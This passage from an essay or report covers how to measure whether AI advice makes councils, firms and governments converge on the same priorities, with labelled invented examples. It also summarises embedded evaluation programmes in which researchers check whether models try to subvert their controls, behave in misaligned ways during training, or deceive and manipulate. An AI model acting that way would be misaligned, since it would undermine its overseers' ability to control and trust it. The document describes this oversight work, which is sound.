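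Even full delegation does not always reduce variety. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, each analyse the same data on immigration and support for social policy 20 times. Codex used as wide a range of methods as human research teams, and Claude Code ran about three times as many analyses per attempt. However, the agents' initial plans were more uniform. All 40 plans included at least 12 analyses, compared with 40% of the human teams' plans. The result suggests that one model can take many approaches to a question if an institution runs it repeatedly, but a city that asks for one memo gets only one of those approaches.

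### The narrowing of scientific topics

The largest study of AI and the choice of problems, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not.

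To measure the range of topics, the researchers placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew equal-sized random batches of papers and measured how wide a region each batch covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. This held in all six sciences and in more than 70% of their subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that the scientists who wrote them built less on each other's work.

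This does not show that AI narrowed science as a whole. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, and papers that share any one method might cover a narrower range of topics than all the rest. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause. Most of the AI in their sample was older software for analysing data, which does not advise anyone on what to study. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI were more novel on average, though this depended on how the researchers used it.

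The likely mechanism applies to governments better than the 4.63% figure does. Hao and colleagues found that AI use concentrated in areas with plentiful data, while a topic's popularity and funding priority made almost no difference. Governments also have more data on some problems than on others. Every city has figures on late buses but few have figures on mould, so AI could lead many cities to focus on buses even if each used a different model.

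### Early evidence from firms

Direct evidence on strategy is scarce. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) documents widespread AI writing in firms and international organisations but does not measure whether their texts became more alike.

Research gives reasons to expect firms to become alike. Romasanta and colleagues found that leading models share most of their strategic preferences. *Beware the Agentic Convergence Trap* argues that AI systems with the same market data and similar goals can reach identical decisions, and cites pricing in hotels, groceries and housing as examples. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which models kept making similar choices even when the game rewarded being different, while people playing the same games learned to differ.

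Other findings suggest that AI can make firms less alike. *Generative AI May Reduce Corporate Herd Behavior*, a March 2026 study by Wang, Wu and Zhang, found that Chinese firms that adopted generative AI imitated their peers' investments less, especially private and high-tech firms. AI may have given managers information that they previously had to infer from their competitors. But independent-minded managers may be quicker to adopt AI, which would produce the same pattern.

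In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic experiments on investor herding with AI agents in place of people. They report that the agents relied more on their own private information and less on market trends than people did, although certain instructions to maximise profit could make them herd. Such agents can still converge if their private information comes from the same model. *Striking the Balance* tries to reconcile the two effects by theorising that a moderate focus on AI makes a firm's strategy more distinctive, while a heavy focus makes it more like other firms' strategies.

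### A procedure for measuring convergence

No standard test exists for whether institutions are converging because of AI. The following procedure is a proposal:

1. Choose institutions that produce the same kind of plan, including some that do not use AI. Collect their plans from several years before and after adoption.
2. Record which model each institution used, when it started, and whether it used AI to choose priorities or only to write.
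3. Have coders who do not know which institutions used AI list the problems, framings, options and rankings in each plan.
4. Calculate how similar each pair of plans is, before and after.
5. Compare the change among adopters with the change among the others.

For lists of priorities, a simple measure is the Jaccard similarity:

J = priorities in both plans ÷ priorities in either plan

If two councils have five priorities each and share three of them, they have seven distinct priorities between them, so their similarity is 3 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.43. To compare shares of money or attention, the evaluator can use the total variation distance between the two councils' budgets or agendas.

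The evaluator should measure wording separately, as Burtch did with code. Automatic similarity scores on whole texts are risky because plans with different content can score highly. An evaluator who uses them should first check how high unrelated priorities score in plans written before AI.

Here are results from an invented study of 80 councils, half of which adopted AI:

| Pair of councils | Similarity before | Similarity after | Change |
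|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the same model | 0.30 | 0.43 | +0.13 |
| Both use AI, from different vendors | 0.30 | 0.41 | +0.11 |
| Neither uses AI | 0.31 | 0.36 | +0.05 |

Councils without AI also became more alike, perhaps because all of them faced a rise in fuel prices. Subtracting their change leaves convergence of 0.08 for councils with the same model and 0.06 for those with different ones. In this example, most of the convergence would remain if the councils bought from rival vendors.

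The 40 adopters form 780 pairs but produce only 40 plans a year, so an evaluator who treated the pairs as independent would be far too confident. A better test is to shuffle the label "adopter" among the 80 councils many times and count how often the shuffled labels produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters does not rule out every other explanation for similarity. Councils that adopt AI may also hire the same consultants or belong to the same professional network. The evaluator should record these links for every pair of councils, then compare pairs that use AI with pairs that don't but have the same links. Assigning AI by lottery would control for these links better. The consultants may also use AI, in which case removing their influence removes part of AI's influence too.

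Coders need to check separately for copied legislation. They can search for each provision in earlier laws, national templates and neighbouring cities' plans, then calculate the similarity with and without the copied provisions. Neither figure is always the right one, because an institution can use AI to copy. Kingsland's city manager, for example, had ChatGPT rewrite another county's proposal.

The evaluator should also count the problems that no council in a group takes up, because average similarity does not show which problems have disappeared. Suppose mould has a 10% chance of appearing in each adopter's plan. If the 40 councils decide independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁴⁰, about 1.5%. If they all follow the same advice, that chance can be as high as 90%. Both groups must be the same size, since a larger group will cover more problems by chance.

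Some plans forecast figures that can be checked later, such as population or tax revenue. For these, the evaluator can calculate the correlation between different councils' errors, once before adoption and once after, and put each result into the shared-error formula.

### Good practice and surviving variety

Convergence can be an improvement. If a hundred cities start sending tax reminders because their models' advice reflects evidence that reminders work, the cities become more alike and collect more tax. Institutions also benefit from common accounting rules and compatible software. The procedure should therefore separate convergence on methods supported by good evidence from convergence on priorities, where cities with different problems have reasons to differ. If cities with serious mould and cities with none end up with the same list of priorities, at least some of those lists are probably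 wrong.

AI may also replace advice that was already uniform. Fortune (2026) suggests that AI assistance may be a new form of an old problem, and Romasanta and colleagues compare a model's strategic advice to that of a junior consultant. A city could end up with a more distinctive plan than before if it stopped hiring the consultants its neighbours use and asked a model to read its own residents' complaints.

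Personal context may preserve more of this variety. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) warns that shared models may pull writers towards similar language, and also examines personalised models that adapt to each author. However, that paper is about style, and personalisation could also entrench an institution's old priorities. Prompts can help too, but perhaps less than they seem to. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to be startling poets, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

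How long convergence lasts also depends on the consequences of following the advice. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, AI agents agreed to an extreme degree on the first day, but whether the agreement lasted depended on how the market's prices, capacities and ratings responded. Firms that all pursue the same customers will soon see their profits fall and have a reason to look elsewhere, whereas councils that all neglect mould learn of the problem only if tenants, journalists or auditors point it out.

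## Judging the results and assigning responsibility for the test

An evaluator may have evidence from audits, experiments, records, trials and comparisons between institutions. Each type of evidence is suited to a different question, and many wrong conclusions come from using evidence about one question to answer another.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
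|---|---|---|
| Leaning: repeated tests of the model | Which problems, framings and options the model tends to propose or omit | Whether anyone asks for this advice or follows it |
| Susceptibility: experiments with people | How much the advice changes choices in a set task | Whether the change survives colleagues, deadlines and elections |
| Use: logs, drafts and minutes | Where AI's proposals entered a text and which of them survived | What the institution would have decided without AI |
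| Effect: randomised trials in working institutions | How much difference AI made to the outcomes that researchers measured | Whether other outcomes changed, or what a later model would do |
| Convergence: comparison of many institutions' plans | Whether institutions with AI became more alike than those without it | Whether AI was the cause, unless a lottery decided who got it |

None of the five shows whether the influence was good or bad.

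AlgorithmWatch recounts that after the Trump administration announced its tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out a formula that would produce the numbers. Several chatbots gave the same formula when people asked them how to solve trade deficits. The observers knew what the chatbots suggested and what the government decided, but not whether any official had used a chatbot. The formula was extremely simple, so officials might have thought of it themselves. AlgorithmWatch concedes that the case is unprovable. That is true for outsiders, but an auditor with the officials' prompts and drafts could probably find out whether anyone had asked a chatbot.

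### Three patterns of findings

All the numbers in these three examples are invented. In the first, an audit finds a strong leaning but the records show little use. Officials in the earlier audit listed mould in 50% of their memos, while model A listed it in 8% of its answers. Suppose that 2 of 100 cities have model A write the January memo, and that councils take up whatever the memo lists. The average chance that a city takes up mould then falls by

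0.02 × (50 − 8) = 0.84 percentage points

The model has little influence on cities in general but a great deal on two of them. If half the cities adopted it, the average would fall by 21 points without any change in the model. The evaluator should warn the two cities now and keep measuring use.

The opposite pattern is heavy use with no detectable shift, as when most officials consult a model every week but a trial finds no significant change in the agenda. The officials may check the advice well, or the trial may have been too small to detect a change. To tell which, the evaluator should decide beforehand how large a shift would matter, and then look at the whole 95% interval. Suppose 3 points would matter and the estimate is 0.5. An interval from −6 to 7 would be uninformative, but with an interval from −1 to 2, the evaluator could report that a shift of 3 points is unlikely.

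Even a narrow interval can mislead if offices in the comparison group use AI on free accounts. Suppose that 80% of the offices with the official model use AI for planning, and that 60% of the others do so too. If using AI moves an office's agenda by 5 points, the trial will find a difference of only

(0.80 − 0.60) × 5 = 1 point

A null result also applies only to what the evaluator measured. An evaluator who tracks only the share of the agenda given to buses would miss the change if every item about them shifted from staffing to congestion.

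As a safeguard, evaluators can check that their measure detects a known change. In the eight-week chatbot experiment, one open conversation moved support for basic income by 21 points. This showed that the survey was sensitive enough, so the tiny effect of the covert remarks was a real finding. In a study of councils, the evaluator could secretly move a few items from housing to transport in some of the plans and see whether the coders' totals reflect the change.

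In the third pattern, no single institution can find an effect, but there is one across all of them. Suppose that a lottery gives 100 councils the same model and leaves another 100 without it. The share of a council's agenda that goes to buses typically changes by about 5 points a year for ordinary reasons, and the model adds 2 points. A council that examines its own records can't distinguish those 2 points from normal variation. For the two groups, however, the standard error of the difference is

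5 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.7 points

If the measured difference is 2 points, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.4, and the right conclusion is that the model is shifting agendas. Each council was still correct to report that it had found nothing, so nobody would detect the effect without collecting the results from all 200 councils.

### When influence warrants action

Institutions ask for advice because it might change their minds, so influence alone is no reason to intervene. The case for intervening is stronger when the influence is hidden, hard to reverse, shared by many institutions, or contrary to an institution's own aims.

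Influence is hidden when the people responsible for a decision don't know that AI helped to determine it. Kingsland's councillors, for example, did not know that ChatGPT had drafted the data centre ordinance. AlgorithmWatch cites a warning from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, that chatbot answers may reach senior officials and then ministers without anyone considering the trade-offs. A councillor who knows that a model chose the memo's five subjects can at least ask what it left out. Labelling every text that AI helped to write would achieve less, because people would soon ignore the label. Staff should disclose when AI selected the problems or options, but they need not disclose spelling corrections.

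Some decisions are much harder to undo than others. The invented city can take up the issue of mould next January, but it cannot easily buy back a bus depot once a developer has built flats there.

When many offices use the same AI model, one update can change the advice they all get on the same day. According to AlgorithmWatch, Britain's Ministry of Justice made a deal with OpenAI to give 2,500 civil servants ChatGPT Enterprise. If several officials reach the same view, their minister may take this for independent agreement, although they may all have asked the same model similar questions.

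The strongest reason to act is that the AI's influence conflicts with the institution's stated aims, because the evaluator then doesn't have to decide which policy is best. If a council promised to halve the number of mouldy flats and mould disappeared from its agenda after it adopted a model, that is a problem by the council's own standard. The evaluator should use aims set before the AI was adopted, or promises that people wrote themselves. Last year's AI-drafted plan may name buses as the council's main aim, and a test based on that plan could miss the shift away from mould. This criterion is weaker when aims conflict, as election promises often do.

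A small, disclosed and reversible shift in one city needs little more than a note in the next review, even if the evidence for it is very strong. An institution should act on weaker evidence when it is about to do something irreversible, or when many others rely on the same model. It should also decide in advance what would trigger a review. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST, March 2026) describes practitioners asking for such "deviation thresholds", which require a record of how things stood at the start.

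### Minimum human participation and tests of reversibility

For high-stakes fields such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. If AI systems held two of the nine seats on the invented council, where five votes decide, the two AIs and three people could settle any question. Requiring every decisive coalition to include at least four people would prevent this. Albania already has an "AI Minister", Diella, designed to handle public procurement.

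Such a rule is clear and easy to check, but it would not have helped the tenants with mould, because all nine councillors were human and the model only wrote the memo. To cover agenda-setting, the rule would also have to guarantee that people can add matters and options without going through the AI, and auditors would have to check that they sometimes do. Counting people also does not measure how much they think for themselves. Five councillors who all rely on the same memo satisfy the rule as well as five who have each read the complaints. Participation thresholds are worth having as a legal minimum, but they are a poor measure of influence.

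Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making. To keep that option, organisations would need to retain human expertise, institutional knowledge and working arrangements for deliberation. Beyond some point, the skills and political standing needed to take decisions back may no longer exist. Nobody has shown where that point lies, so an institution can't yet use a test of reversibility to measure how close it is, but it can use one to check whether it is losing the ability to restore human decision-making.

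One possible test, proposed here, is to have a few staff write part of the plan each year from the original documents, without AI or last year's plan. The evaluator records how long they take and how many of the main problems they find. The staff should be chosen at random, because a few veterans could keep passing the test for years after everyone else no longer could.

Recovering the skill does not immediately undo past influence. If the city in the earlier invented budget stopped using AI after five years, the shift from housing to transport would first fall below $1 million in the ninth budget made without AI if 80% of the shift carried over each year, or in the second if only half did. A test of reversibility should therefore measure both how long old priorities last and whether staff can set new ones.

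### What embedded assessors can see

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, a team from METR is getting employee-like access to report on the risks of building the company's models. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. Even with that understanding, they would still learn little about strategic influence, because Anthropic itself sees little of what governments do with its models.

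Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, adds that the six METR researchers have company laptops and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of information, including customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. The exception for customer data is reasonable, since a ministry that is a customer did not agree to have METR publish its drafts. But it might also prevent the researchers from publishing any evidence they find of influence on a customer.

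Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting company Accenture, knows far more about customers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how Accenture helps businesses and governments use AI, but the work the two companies have agreed on is testing models, their alignment and their safeguards. Accenture also has a conflict of interest, because it would be awkward for it to find that systems it had installed were changing its clients' priorities. According to AlgorithmWatch, Accenture partly developed Redbox, the British government's former chatbot. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Less than a thousandth of either sum would pay the 400 officials in the planning experiment proposed earlier.

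OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the initial assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". Their subjects fit that description:

- Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
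- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

None of this covers customers' decisions. Transluce comes closest, because its staff could ask whether the tests would notice a model that leaves out options. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's and that it cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Mowshowitz argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces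 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes it as much more restrictive. The criticism is fair, but even full access to OpenAI would not show what a customer such as a city council does with a memo.

These arrangements do let evaluators observe one kind of institution that relies heavily on AI, the developers themselves. METR's team at Anthropic could record which research projects began as a model's suggestion and which managers dropped on a model's advice. The results might still be ambiguous. After its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

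### What NIST reports about monitoring after release

Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants and reviewed 87 papers to find out how organisations monitor AI systems after release. Their categories include large-scale impacts, but the report covers only an AI system and the components that interact with it directly, and excludes measurements of society or the wider economy. A model's tendency to omit certain options would fall within that scope, but a change in a council's agenda probably would not.

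The report is more useful as a list of obstacles, several of which also apply to strategic influence. Researchers know too little about how AI and its users affect each other over time, and one participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", meaning changes in users' behaviour caused by using the systems. Incident logs are poor at recording harm that is spread across thousands of people and may be invisible in any one case. Developers may be unable to share activity logs because of their privacy commitments to business customers. Employers often do not know which AI services staff use on their own devices, the same problem that reduced the measured effect to 1 point in the invented trial.

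Participants also repeatedly asked who should do the monitoring. Rao and colleagues list this as an open question, so an agency that read the report would learn why monitoring is difficult but not whether it was the agency's responsibility.

### Dividing the work

Developers are best placed to test their models' leanings, because they can run thousands of requests before each release. They should publish the results and the date of every update, which evaluators need to interpret trials. They could also publish how often users ask for help with setting priorities, without revealing who asked. But a developer has little reason to look hard for a leaning that might put off customers.

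Institutions that use AI should keep the prompts and drafts and run the comparisons, since only they know how they reached a decision. But they too may dislike the results. A participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust organisations to monitor their own compliance, given how often compliance fails.

Public auditors could check a sample of that work and combine results from many institutions, which is the only way to find the third pattern. They already examine government spending, and Switzerland's Federal Audit Office has reported on AI in government. They would need more technical staff. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that many American agencies lack the capacity to oversee algorithms. Most firms have no such auditor, so their boards would have to commission the work. Universities and independent evaluators should design the measures and repeat the developers' audits.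 Gasser and colleagues recommend using several evaluators with different incentives, so that no single interest controls the process.

Transluce's terms could be a model for how an auditor reports on confidential material. The public report will list the access Transluce requested and what OpenAI refused, and an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete version. An auditor of ministries could likewise publish totals and give the full findings to a committee of parliament.

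A sceptic could object that all of this belongs to public administration and management research, not AI safety, and much of that objection is right. Scholars in those fields have studied agendas, advisers and budgets for decades, and they developed most of the methods for studying institutions. Safety evaluators know little about how a transport department works. They are also scarce, and studying council agendas would take time away from their work on biological weapons. The term "safety" would also be too broad to be useful if it covered every way in which software affects an organisation.

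Researchers who study institutions cannot do this work alone, because they cannot test an unreleased model and may not know that a vendor changed its model halfway through their study. Safety assessments also depend on what these studies find, since Anthropic's low estimate of risk assumes that no major government relies heavily on such systems. It makes sense for public administration researchers to lead the studies of institutions and for safety evaluators to audit the models, which would take only a small part of the evaluators' time.

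### Gaming, privacy and surveillance

Once these measures affect budgets or reputations, people will find ways around them. Gasser and colleagues recall that Volkswagen wrote software to recognise an emissions test and change how the car ran during it. A department could do something similar with much less effort. The share of agenda items that AI proposed first excludes anything the user mentioned in the prompt, so staff could get ideas from a chatbot on a phone and then type them into the official one as their own.

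Gasser and colleagues recommend using several measures that constrain one another, with sunset clauses so that each measure expires unless it is shown to still work. An evaluator could check the records of AI's proposals against the resulting agenda. If AI's recorded share of proposals falls to zero while the agenda keeps moving towards the model's known leanings, the records are probably no longer reliable. Participants in the NIST workshops warned of the streetlight effect, in which people search where data are easy to find. For example, an institution might count AI-written words because they are easy to count, although the total is weak evidence of who chose the priorities.

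The records are sensitive. An auditor looking for AI's influence sees what officials asked, when they asked it and how quickly they approved the answer. A manager could use the same logs to find out which officials are slow, unsure or privately doubtful of the minister's policy. Removing names may not be enough to protect them. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of activity can identify a user. Auditors should therefore sample by decision rather than by person, and delete the raw logs when they finish. Staff representatives should help write the rules, which should forbid managers from using the material in appraisals or disciplinary cases.

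Publishing only totals protects ordinary staff, but it can hide the people with the most influence. For example, a rule against reporting on groups of fewer than ten would conceal a chief of staff whose one memo sets the year's agenda. Ministers and their closest advisers should accept more scrutiny than junior officials, at least of the documents they base decisions on. Governments have so far disclosed little. AlgorithmWatch reports that Britain released seven of the technology secretary's ChatGPT prompts to *New Scientist* but rejected requests for broader lists as "vexatious".

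Monitoring can also change what it measures. If officials think someone will read their prompts, they may stop asking about embarrassing problems, and those problems may drop off the agenda. The evaluator could then blame the model for an omission that the audit caused. To check for this, an institution could start the audit on a randomly chosen date in each office and see whether officials ask about embarrassing problems less often afterward.
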